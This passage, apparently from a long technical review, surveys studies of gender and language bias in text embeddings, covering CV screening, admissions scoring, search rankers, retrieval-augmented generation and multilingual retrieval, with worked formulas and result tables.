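Sent-Debias reduced this association, but the true positive rates hardly changed. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier correctly identified male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female surgeons. Even a RoBERTa model that had random weights instead of pretrained ones ended up with nearly the same pattern of gaps across the 28 occupations (a correlation of 0.93), although its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% with pretraining.

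In the unaltered model, the intrinsic measure correlated with the gaps at 0.43. A regression suggested that the correlation arose mostly because both reflected the same imbalances in society. A 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of the female to the male true positive rate. Reducing the intrinsic bias by as much as Sent-Debias did for nurses corresponded to an increase of only 0.5% in that ratio.

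But balancing the numbers of men and women within each occupation also had little effect, so the share of women can't be the whole cause. Steed and colleagues consider that share a proxy for other differences in how the biographies describe men and women. In their second task, recognising toxic comments, deleting all identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in the model without pretraining, so a pretrained model can have biases that the task data don't contain.

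However, fine-tuning doesn't always undo earlier debiasing. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained models on one task with a debiasing objective, then fine-tuned them on another without it. Steed and colleagues cite this work as evidence that debiasing a model before fine-tuning can reduce bias in later tasks.

### Predicting the gap with a probe

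Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, instead debiased the task data, fine-tuned RoBERTa on it and examined how the vectors changed. They used two measures, CEAT and "compression", which is higher when a probe can learn to predict gender accurately from few examples. Then they froze the encoder and retrained the final classification layer on the original biographies.

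The last two columns of the table give the correlation between an occupation's true positive rate gap and its share of women. A value of zero would mean that the gaps don't follow the gender imbalance of the occupations.

| Fine-tuning data | CEAT | Compression | Correlation | After retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Copies added to balance genders | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
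| Biographies removed to balance genders | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women greatly reduced the correlation, but the vectors contained almost as much gender information as before. The final layer had learned to use this information less. When Orgad and colleagues retrained that layer on the unbalanced data, most of the bias came back. Balancing the data also made decisions fairer when they kept the encoder frozen throughout, so the improvement did not require changing the vectors.

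Compression predicted bias better than CEAT did. In occupation prediction, compression explained 5% of the variance in the total true positive rate gap before retraining and 45% after, compared with 2% and 4% for CEAT. For this task, compression therefore predicted the bias a new classifier might learn from the vectors better than the bias of the existing one. In coreference, compression explained 82% of the variance in the F1 gap before retraining, compared with 25% for CEAT.

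This advantage depends on the data. Orgad and colleagues ran their occupation probe on the same biographies they used to measure the gaps. When Orgad and Belinkov ran it on a different dataset, the relationship disappeared, with an r² of 0.025. A probe score published with an encoder may therefore be a poor predictor of how a company's CV classifier will behave.

### Why these findings are compatible

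The studies changed different parts of the product w · s. Strong debiasing reduced s in vectors that stayed fixed, which left the classifier with less gender information. Steed and colleagues reduced s and then fine-tuned the encoder, which could relearn gender differences from the biographies. Orgad and colleagues changed w by balancing the data, but s remained large enough for a retrained layer to use. WEAT measures associations between chosen words, and these may have little to do with the texts or weights of a particular task.

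The assumption that less bias in the vectors means less bias in the decisions is therefore weak. It is most likely to hold when the vectors stay fixed, the classifier can't recover what debiasing removed, and the bias measure uses texts like those in the task. A literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise notes that intrinsic bias scores can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

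### Ranking CVs by name

Some recruitment systems rank CVs by their cosine similarity to a job description, without training a classifier. For embeddings of length 1, the job description's vector takes the place of w, and there is no later training to compensate for a change in the CV vectors.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested this kind of ranking with three encoders adapted from the language model Mistral-7B: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They used 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. At the top of each CV they added a first name typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women, with 20 names per group, and the surname Williams. They then selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each job description and tested whether the groups appeared equally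 often. They ran 27 tests for each comparison between groups, one for each combination of encoder and occupation.

| Comparison | Male names preferred | Female names preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White names only | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black names only | 4 | 18 | 5 |

The first row suggests a preference for men, but in the other two, female names won more often than male ones, among both White and Black names. The rows don't strictly contradict each other, because each comparison takes the top 10% of a different pool and counts significant results rather than the size of the differences. Still, they are a reason not to treat the 14 wins in 27 tests as evidence of a general preference for men.

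The preferences also didn't follow occupational stereotypes. GritLM favored female names for engineers, of whom 15.4% are women in the United States, and for marketing and sales managers and miscellaneous sales workers. An association test that found "engineer" closer to male words would have wrongly predicted a preference for male names.

Race appeared to have a larger effect than gender, but the result depended on how common the names were. White names were preferred in about 85% of tests when they were about 5.5 times as common in a large text corpus as the Black names, a ratio Wilson and Caliskan chose to reflect the US population. When the names were equally common, Black names were preferred in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Name frequency can't explain the gender results in the same way, because the male and female names within each race were about equally common.

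The significance tests probably overstate the significance of the results, because they treat documents that share the same few CVs and names as independent observations. The occupation with the fewest CVs had 20, and pairing each with 80 names produced 1,600 documents.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) builds on this design with 100 names per group. It also swaps names within a group and makes irrelevant formatting changes, which provide a baseline. If replacing one White woman's name with another changes the ranking as much as replacing it with a man's name, the ranking is unstable but not necessarily biased against women. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses Wilson and Caliskan's data, so it is not an independent replication.

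Results for generative models differ widely. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 of them for gender bias by comparing their rates of yes answers for male and female candidates. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. These models don't rank candidates by embeddings, but the variation is another reason not to assume that newer encoders have the same biases as the three Mistral-based ones.

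Tests based on names may also poorly predict bias in systems that rewrite CVs before encoding them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts fields such as role, skills and education from each CV, and the encoder processes only that text. This presumably removes names, but other cues to gender can remain. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study in which women's CVs more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained words like "repaired" and "competed".

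### An admissions model with biased labels

Companies and universities often train models on past decisions, which may have been unfair. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied this problem with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17.

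The researchers treated these scores as correct and created biased versions of them. For each person, they drew a random amount with an average of b, which they added to men's scores and subtracted from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. They could then compare a model trained on the biased scores with the original scores.

They embedded the CVs, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, keeping 250 numbers for each type of document. A linear model then predicted the biased scores from these embeddings and some structured data that had no gender field.

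#### How the bias reaches the predictions

A probe predicted gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that it gave a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 99.6% of the time.

A model trained on the biased scores learns the average score for applications with similar embeddings. If an embedding implies a probability π that the applicant is male, the average adjustment is

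bπ − b(1 − π) = 2bπ − b

To measure the effect, Isley and colleagues made male and female versions of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and memberships such as fraternities. The male version had a π that was 0.912 higher on average. Its advantage in the predicted score should therefore be

bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The measured values matched this formula almost perfectly. The male version of an application scored about 1.15 points higher with b = 1 and about 3.9 points higher with b = 2.5. When the model admitted the top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. The average original score of those admitted also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

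The −0.67 means that the model favoured women when trained on the original scores. Isley and colleagues attribute this to information that the embeddings represent poorly. If women have more of some valued experience that the embeddings don't capture well, the model can use gender as a substitute. Women's advantage almost vanished when they added detailed measures of academic performance and other qualifications.

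They suggest that the same mechanism could explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions.

#### Three ways to remove gender

Replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones reduced the probe's AUC only to 81.2%. A test that swaps "he" for "she" then finds no bias, because the model's input no longer contains those words, but real men and women can still receive different scores. For example, if the neutral text of a typical man implies a π of 0.7 and that of a typical woman a π of 0.3, the man still gains 0.8 points when b = 1.

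Completely erasing gender information would prevent this, but it would also make women's share of those admitted equal their share of applicants. If women were better qualified on average, this would exclude some women who deserved a place. Isley and colleagues rejected erasure for this reason and did not test it on the applications.

They also tried averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This removes any direct effect of the swapped words, including the advantage for women that had compensated for missing information. Averaging produced an admitted class with fewer women and weaker academic preparation than their preferred method did.

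#### Scoring applications with a rubric

Isley and colleagues propose replacing the general-purpose embedding with a "rubric embedding", a list of scores on written criteria. They developed 396 measures with the admissions staff: 335 of academic performance, 39 of the recommendation letters, 14 of the essays and 8 of work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on these measures, and a model then used those scores to predict the biased admission scores.

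Swapping the applicant's gender had almost no effect on these predictions. Of the methods tested, the rubric model admitted the most gender-balanced and best-qualified class at every level of b. It predicted the biased scores less accurately than the general embeddings did, but the original scores more accurately. Lower measured accuracy can therefore be an improvement when the labels are biased.

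The experiment's design favours the rubric in two ways. The staff whose scores were treated as correct also helped write the criteria, and the artificial bias depended only on gender, not on the content of the application. If real evaluators undervalued public service, for example, and women did more of it, a rubric model would learn to give it too little weight. Recommendation letters can also be biased before any model reads them. The evidence comes from a single programme, and the rubric took a lot of expert work.

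### Changing the data or the vectors

For a classifier with accurate but unbalanced labels, balancing the training data is an easy first step. On Bias in Bios, Orgad and colleagues found that this brought a large improvement, but Steed and colleagues found almost none. One possible reason is that Orgad and colleagues left pronouns in the balanced biographies, while Steed and colleagues removed them. Balancing may teach a classifier to ignore "she" without affecting its use of subtler signs of gender. Adding gender-swapped copies of biographies made no clear difference in Tokpo and colleagues' tests.

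Balancing the numbers of men and women in a dataset can't correct unfair labels. If past evaluators gave every man an extra point, the balanced dataset still contains that extra point. Developers then need better labels or inputs that reveal less about gender, along with some trustworthy labels to test the result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) deliberately trains models on biased suitability scores, using vectors from nine encoders, and keeps unbiased scores to judge the rankings against.

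Task data also matter when developers fine-tune an encoder to match CVs with jobs. *ConFit v2* (2025) reports that adding gender back to anonymised training CVs, about 72% of which came from men, widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%. The gap widened by only about 6% when training used harder negatives, which are unsuitable CVs that closely resemble suitable ones. The paper suggests that this is because gender is less useful for telling the two apart.

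A company that ranks CVs with an unmodified encoder has no training labels to correct, but it can change the text before encoding, edit the vectors or use a different encoder. Debiasing is more likely to reduce bias in this ranking because no classifier learns new weights afterwards. However, editing the vectors can make them worse at matching CVs to jobs, so the company should compare the ranks of equally qualified men and women and check that suitable candidates still rank near the top.

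## Effects on search and retrieval-augmented generation

Dense retrieval is used to rank CVs, and the same kinds of encoder are used to search web pages, encyclopedia articles and company documents. Researchers measure gender preference in search results either by counting gendered words in the top documents or by comparing the scores of documents that differ only in gender.

### Counting gendered words

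Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) took the first approach in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* Their measure, rank bias, uses lists of 32 male and 32 female words. In its simplest version, it is the share of the top-ranked documents that contain a male word minus the share that contain a female word, averaged over all queries.

Suppose the first result contains male words but no female words, the second contains both and the third contains neither. Male words appear in 2/3 of the results and female words in 1/3, so the rank bias is the difference, 0.33. A variant called average rank bias averages the values after one, two and three results (1, 0.5 and 0.33), which gives 0.61. With the same documents in reverse order, it would be 0.11.

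Rekabsaz and Schedl used 1,765 queries that crowd workers had judged to contain no reference to gender. All seven ranking methods showed a male bias. In the top ten results, rank bias was 0.039 for BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, and 0.052 and 0.056 for two sizes of BERT. For four older neural models, it was between 0.041 and 0.047. Starting these four models from GloVe vectors instead of random ones increased the bias or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons.

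The differences are small. Replacing BM25 with the more biased BERT model shifts the balance by about one document for every six queries. Rank bias also ignores relevance, so a better ranker could get a higher bias score because the relevant passages mention men more often. The BERT models were rerankers that read the query and document together, so the result doesn't directly apply to sentence embeddings.

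Word lists can also misjudge documents. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb et al., 2025) gives the example of a passage about a boy at a clinic that mentions "his mother" and "her sons". Counting gendered words makes the passage look balanced, although the patient is male. On one dataset, a measure based on word counts separated neutral from gendered documents with 57% accuracy, while GPT-4o sorted them into male, female and neutral with 91% accuracy. On ordinary web passages, GPT-4o's advantage almost disappeared (78% and 80%).

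Mousavian and colleagues also compared rankers on 20 of the queries from 2020, using human labels. They measured exposure, the share of the top ten that each gender receives when higher ranks count more. The gap between men and women was 0.035 for BM25 and 0.009 for BERT. This reverses the order found in 2020, but 20 queries are too few to be conclusive. Their combined fairness scores imply much larger gaps within single queries, averaging about 0.29 for BM25 and 0.26 for BERT. These gaps mostly cancel out across queries because some queries return results that lean male and others return results that lean female.

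### Documents that differ only in gender

The second approach holds a document's content constant and varies only its gendered wording. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) contains 118 gender-neutral queries in seven categories, including careers, child care and appearance. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, each written in male, female and neutral versions, for 708 documents in total. For the query "how to become ceo", the male version of the relevant document is titled "What enables some men to become CEOs?", and the other versions replace "men" with "women" or "people". A retrieval system with no gender preference should score the three versions about equally.

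The dataset is small, and Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that its queries and annotations reflect a Western view of gender. Gender may also be relevant to some of the queries. For example, the US Navy has had different hair rules for men and women, so a sailor who searches for "us navy hair regulations" could reasonably prefer the version for their gender.

Chen and colleagues used these documents in their August 2026 study of five encoders. Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the female version below the male one. An encoder can therefore give a document a lower score for mentioning gender at all, as well as score male wording above female wording.

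### Tracing the signal through the encoder

To find out where these gaps arise, Chen and colleagues used two techniques that swap values between runs of the same network. The first, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. Encode the lower-scoring version of a document and store the values inside the network.
2. Do the same with the higher-scoring version.
3. Encode the lower-scoring version again, but replace one internal value with its counterpart from the second run.

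If the score rises, the replaced value carries part of the difference. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect as

effect = (s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²)

Suppose the two versions score 50 and 53, and the patch raises the lower score to 52. The effect is 2/√10, or 0.63. If the scores were 50 and 50.3 and the patch again closed two thirds of the gap, the effect would be only 0.19. Pairs with nearly equal scores therefore have little influence on the results.

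Activation patching shows where the signal is but not its route, because changing a value affects everything after it. Path patching isolates the connection between a sender and a receiver later in the network. The sender is usually an attention head, one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. After the two initial runs, a third run inserts the sender's value from the higher-scoring version and records what reaches the receiver. A fourth run encodes the lower-scoring version again and inserts only that recorded value, so any change in the score must have passed through the receiver.

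The gender signal was present in the input embeddings, the vectors that the encoder looks up for words like "men" and "women" before its first layer. It reached the final embedding mainly through a few attention heads in the later layers. In the DistilBERT models, which have six layers with 12 heads each, two heads in the last layer had the strongest effects and three in the fifth layer had weaker ones. The same heads mattered for comparisons of male with female, male with neutral, and female with neutral wording. BERT had a similar pattern, but in MiniLM the signal was spread over more heads.

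The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be, because three of them are versions of DistilBERT, which is a compressed version of BERT. All five are small, older encoders, and none is adapted from a large language model.

As a check, Chen and colleagues replaced the output of each identified head with its average over all documents. This shrank the score gaps, most of all between male and female versions, but the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions remained. In these pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?" The researchers concluded that the heads carry information about matching terms as well as gender.

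Attention patterns supported this conclusion, since the heads attended more to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. However, these encoders process a document without seeing the query, so the heads can't match words against it. They more likely attend to words central to the document's topic, which are often the words people search for.

### Steering at two points

Chen and colleagues then tried to control the preference by steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal values while it runs. They averaged the differences in these values between the male and female versions, multiplied the result by a coefficient between −5 and 5, and added it either to the input embedding of the gendered word or to the output of the late attention heads. They tested this on 100 documents.

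Steering the input embeddings in either direction shrank the male–female gap. If the vector controlled gender specifically, opposite coefficients should have had opposite effects, so Chen and colleagues think the steering may merely add noise that drowns out the gendered word. Direction did matter at the attention heads, where a coefficient of 5 favoured female versions and −5 favoured male ones.

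Steering at the heads thus offers more control, but the study did not measure whether the encoders still ranked relevant documents first. The steering vector may also change how strongly the embedding represents topic words if the directions for gender and topic overlap. Suppose a query and a relevant document both have the embedding (0.6, 0.8) because they share a topic word, and the gender direction is (1, 0). Their dot product is 1. Removing the gender direction from the document leaves (0, 0.8), and the dot product falls to 0.64, although neither text mentions gender. If both embeddings were (0, 1) instead, the dot product would stay at 1.

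Switching off a whole attention head removes its information about both gender and topic. The two may still be separable, because each head in DistilBERT outputs 64 numbers, so gender and topic could lie in different directions. The closer those directions are, the more a targeted edit to remove gender would reduce search relevance. Chen and colleagues leave the problem of separating them to future work.

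*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) suggests that another architecture can partly separate gender from other information. The experiment used a language model that represents each word by several "sense" vectors, which capture different aspects of the word. Halving the weight of the two senses that best separated pairs such as "he" and "she" reduced rank bias in the top ten results from 0.047 to 0.039. It also reduced ranking quality from 0.402 to 0.395 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top. Both changes were small, and this model scores queries and documents together instead of producing separate embeddings.

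### From retrieved documents to answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes an answer from the retrieved documents, so a preference in the retriever can affect what people read even if they never see the ranking. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 145 questions such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Each question can be answered correctly with either a man or a woman, so a system can be accurate and still name mostly men.

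Each document or answer scores 1 if it is about a woman, −1 if it is about a man, and 0 if it concerns both or neither. The average over all questions gives a bias between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues relate the biases of the components by

R = sE + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system's answers, E is the bias of the top retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the language model when it answers without documents. The sensitivity s measures how strongly a change in the retriever affects the answers. The noise term ε covers other effects of adding a document, such as those of its quality or relevance.

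Kim and colleagues varied E by fine-tuning GTE-base, a retriever with 109 million parameters. They used a contrastive loss that pulled questions towards documents about women and pushed them away from documents about men. To preserve search quality, they trained only the last few layers of some versions and averaged the new weights of others with the original weights. This produced 60 retrievers for gender and 60 for a parallel study of political bias. They paired 20 of the gender retrievers with each of six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B.

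The relationship between the retriever's gender bias and the answers' gender bias was nearly linear for all six models. The answers became balanced when the retriever leaned towards women by about 0.3 to 0.4. If each retrieved document were about one person, a bias of 0.38 would mean that 69% of the documents were about women.

The published figures for the smallest Llama model illustrate the calculation. With the original retriever, E was −0.25 and R was −0.62. R reached zero at an E of 0.38. The sensitivity is therefore

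s = (0 − (−0.62)) / (0.38 − (−0.25)) = 0.62 / 0.63 ≈ 0.98

At E = 0, the line gives R = −0.62 + 0.98 × 0.25 ≈ −0.37, so a neutral retriever would still leave a clear preference for men. Since L was −0.52, ε is about 0.15, which is a systematic shift rather than random noise.

The language model follows the retriever almost one for one but also adds its own preference, possibly because some documents mention both genders or no person at all. These documents count as neutral in E, but the model still has to name someone and usually names a man.

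#### The cost in relevance

The retrievers that balanced the answers lost almost no search quality. On seven standard test collections, they scored between 0.519 and 0.528 on NDCG for the top result, compared with 0.526 for the original. But these collections cover subjects like science, nutrition and finance, where a person's gender rarely matters, so the results are weak evidence about searches for particular people, where a retriever that favours women is more likely to make mistakes.

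Other methods did worse. Kim and colleagues tried strengthening the part of each query along the embedding of the word "female". This could also balance the answers, but it lowered NDCG to between 0.38 and 0.42, which suggests that this direction encodes more than gender. Choosing randomly among the top three or eight documents hardly changed the bias, because most of those documents were also about men.

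### Does a reversed retriever hide the bias?

One can object that this method masks one bias with another. The language model still favours men, and the retriever has been deliberately biased towards women to compensate. If a company uses the same retriever for an ordinary search page, people will see that bias directly in the results. The two biases can also stop cancelling out when the company replaces the language model.

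Kim and colleagues argue that fairness should be judged by the output of the whole system, since making one component fairer doesn't necessarily make the answers fairer. In their results, a neutral retriever would still leave a bias of −0.37. Retraining a small retriever takes less computation than retraining a large language model, and it avoids the loss of knowledge that comes from deleting documents. The choice of language model made only a modest difference. To offset the bias, the retriever needed a lean of 0.38 with the smallest Llama model and 0.32 with the largest, which has 405 billion parameters.

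Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide further evidence that the retrieved documents alone do not reliably predict the answers. They asked questions with two correct candidates, a man and a woman, and counted how often the system named only one of them. The woman's article was more likely to be among the five documents the language model received on eight of nine topics, yet the system favoured men in its answers on four of the nine.

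The same study also shows that a system's average can hide gender differences on individual topics, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Across five of the topics, the average difference between men and women was −0.04 percentage points, although the typical size of the difference was 1.75 points. Across all nine topics, the differences cancelled out less completely, with an average of −0.64 points and a typical size of 1.69 points.

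Park and colleagues tested a version of Kim and colleagues' method on these questions. Results on most topics favoured women, so they fine-tuned the retriever towards men. They compared this with their own method, which trains a separate reranker for each topic and uses the language model's answers to decide which documents to move up. Positive numbers in the table show by how many percentage points the system favoured men.

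| Topic | Original system | One reversed retriever | One reranker per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | 2.11 | 3.22 | 1.65 |
| Netherlands | 1.94 | 1.72 | −0.51 |
| Human rights | −3.56 | −4.17 | 1.04 |
| Southeast Asia | −4.09 | −1.21 | −2.55 |
| Average size, all nine topics | 1.69 | 1.62 | 0.83 |

The single reversed retriever helped on Southeast Asia but strengthened the preference for male actors and filmmakers. Training a separate retriever for each topic reduced the average size of the bias to 1.18 points, so much of the problem came from applying one correction to every topic. Park and colleagues prefer rerankers because a reranker reads the query and document together and can't remove a document from the pool the retriever found. A retriever has to fit any correction into embeddings that also determine relevance.

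It is therefore sensible to judge bias across the whole system, but an overall bias of zero is not enough. A company that reverses its retriever's bias should check the answers for bias by topic, and check the ranking separately if users can see it.

### Beyond one document and one name

Kim and colleagues gave the language model only the top document, whereas most systems supply several. They used binary gender categories, and nearly everything they measured concerned the names of public figures. They distinguish this from stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, which developers have already trained language models to avoid. A system could name equal numbers of male and female scientists and still describe them in stereotyped ways.

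Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the formula to two, three and five documents by giving each position p its own weight:

R = Σ wₚEₚ + L + ε

The researchers left the retriever unchanged and instead chose documents from separate lists about men and women, which requires a gender label for every document. In the gender bias tests with two documents, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in the answers of all four language models tested. With five documents, it explained at least 97% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 40% for Gemma 2 9B. Some positions had negative weights, meaning that placing a document about a woman there made a female answer slightly less likely.

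The measured bias also depends on the form of the question. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues asked models to choose between two named people, such as Plato and Susanne Langer. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of −0.07 on this task, compared with −0.52 when Kim and colleagues let it name anyone. Adding the top document from a retriever with a bias of −0.8 changed the bias of its answers to −0.8, and adding five documents changed it to −0.66. A retriever bias that offsets the model's bias on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

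Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because they count as 0. Gemma refused 54% of the gender questions when given five documents, and Mistral refused all of them when given none, which gave it a perfect bias score of 0.

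## Measuring language bias in multilingual embeddings

Multilingual encoders map texts in many languages to vectors in a shared space, so a search can compare an English query directly with a German document. The comparison can go wrong if the vectors also encode the language. Suppose an encoder represents each text with three numbers. The first stands for visas, the second for taxes and the third for language, positive for English and negative for German.

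| Text | Vector | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query: visas, English | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | – |
| Document: visas, English | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| Document: taxes, English | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| Document: visas, German | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| Document: taxes, German | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.36 |

The English document about taxes ranks above the German document about visas. But the order within each language is correct, so a test on German documents alone would not reveal the error.

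Let s be the share of a vector's squared length that comes from the language coordinate, here 0.36. The relevant document in the other language has a cosine of 1 − 2s with the query, and the irrelevant document in the same language has a cosine of s. The irrelevant document ranks higher when s is above 1/3. If s were 0.2, the German visa document would score 0.6 and the English tax document 0.2, so language would affect the order only of equally relevant documents.

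### Pools of parallel passages

In an ordinary web collection, most results may be in English because most of the good documents are. Researchers therefore test encoders on pools that contain the same passages in many languages. *LAReQA* (2020) introduced such a test for question answering. It requires correct answers in every language to rank above wrong answers in the query's language, a property it calls strong alignment. The encoder in the example fails this test.

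Later studies build similar pools from existing reading-comprehension datasets. Belebele has 488 passages in 122 language variants, and XQuAD has 240 paragraphs in 12 languages. MLQA covers seven languages, but most of its passages exist in only three or four of them. These pools make relevance independent of language, but they are less realistic because real collections rarely contain every document in every language.

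### What the measures count

Suppose a pool contains documents in four languages, with one relevant document in each. An English query returns ten documents: the relevant ones in English and Spanish, and eight irrelevant ones, of which six are in English, one is in German and one is in Arabic. The common measures give quite different results for this ranking.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
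|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recall | Relevant documents found, in any language | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Target-language recall | Relevant documents found in languages other than the query's | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Languages of irrelevant results | Share of the irrelevant results in the query's language | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Divergence from an even spread | How far the mix of languages differs from equal shares | 0.43 |

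Jang and colleagues define target-language recall in their *SHIFT* paper. For a query q, let R(q) be the set of relevant documents that are not in the query's language. The score for the top k results is the average over all queries of

|top k results for q ∩ R(q)| / |R(q)|

A low score can mean that the encoder favors the query's language or that it represents the other languages badly. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) measures this preference more directly by removing all the relevant documents from the top 20 and counting the languages of the rest. The remaining documents are mostly in one language, which relevance can't explain.

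The divergence compares the share of each language among the results, Q, with a reference share, P:

D = Σ P(language) × log [P(language) / Q(language)]

In the example, P is 0.25 for each language, while Q is 0.7 for English and 0.1 for each of the others. *Mitigating Language Bias in Cross-Lingual Job Retrieval* (Laosaengpha, Tativannarat and colleagues, 2025) uses the languages of the correct answers as the reference, which is fairer when those answers are unevenly distributed across languages. The divergence does not measure relevance, so a search that returned random documents from a balanced pool would score well. It also becomes infinite when a language is missing from the results, unless the calculation replaces the zero probability with a small number.

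#### Why ordinary recall hides the problem

Ordinary recall counts relevant documents in all languages equally, so a search can score reasonably well by finding mainly those in the query's language. Jang and colleagues give an example from MultiEuP-v2, a collection of European Parliament speeches. With English queries, multilingual-e5-large had a recall of 0.302 in the top 20 but a target-language recall of only 0.095.

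The average query had about 20 relevant speeches, eight in English and about 12 in other languages. For a query with these numbers, the two scores would mean that the search found about six relevant speeches, five in English and one in another language. The dataset counts every speech in a debate as relevant to the debate's title, so some of the speeches it missed may be poor matches.

#### Preferring a readable version

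In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that some preference for the query's language is desirable, both for readers and for generated answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions in languages other than English, with the correct XQuAD passage either in English or in the question's language. With the English passage, the model answered less accurately and was less likely to reply in the question's language.

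Their language preference rate is the share of queries for which the query-language version of the right passage scores higher than all its translations. The table gives results for six of the 33 search models they tested, using XQuAD questions in all 12 languages. With no language preference, the rate would be about 8%. Ranking quality is NDCG multiplied by 100, with all versions of the right passage counted as equally relevant.

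| Encoder | Ranking quality | Language preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5% |
| jina-embeddings-v5-small | 90.7 | 65.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4% |
| EmbeddingGemma (first version) | 86.9 | 86.4% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9% |
| LaBSE | 64.7 | 24.0% |

A high preference rate does not by itself show harm. In the three-number example, the rate would be 100% for any s above zero, but irrelevant documents overtake relevant ones only when s exceeds 1/3. EmbeddingGemma usually ranks the query-language version ahead of its translations but still ranks the translations fairly high. Multilingual-e5-large almost always ranks the query-language version ahead and has much lower ranking quality, as expected if irrelevant passages in that language displace good translations. A balanced mix of languages does not guarantee good search results either, since LaBSE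 has the weakest preference of the six models but also the worst ranking quality.

### Arabic and English documents

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, studied search in two collections from the United Arab Emirates, the first containing 390 laws and the second travel information. Every document existed in both Arabic and English. The researchers randomly chose which version of each document to keep and which language to use for each question. A language model wrote about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, and another model judged whether a passage contained the answer.

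The table shows how often the top 20 results included such a passage.

| Question and document | Laws, BGE-M3 | Laws, multilingual-E5 | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, multilingual-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic question, Arabic document | 92% | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| Arabic question, English document | 89% | 51% | 91% | 55% |
| English question, Arabic document | 56% | 41% | 79% | 64% |
| English question, English document | 86% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

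Multilingual-E5 did much worse whenever the question and document were in different languages, as expected if it prefers documents in the question's language. BGE-M3 had difficulty only with English questions about Arabic documents. This may be because it prefers English documents as well as documents in the question's language, and the two preferences roughly cancel out when the question is in Arabic.

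To find the source of the failures, Amiraz and colleagues restricted each search to the language of the correct document. The differences between the four combinations then almost disappeared. Both encoders could therefore match an English question to the right Arabic passage, but they could not reliably rank that passage against English ones, as in the example with visas and taxes.

The missing passages also affected the answers. With BGE-M3, the full system correctly answered 68% of English questions about laws written in English, but only 30% of those about laws written in Arabic.

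### Five encoders compared

In *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (November 2025) compared five multilingual encoders. For one test, they split 7,433 mMARCO passages evenly across 14 languages, with each passage in only one language. An encoder with no language preference would return about 7% of its results in the query's language.

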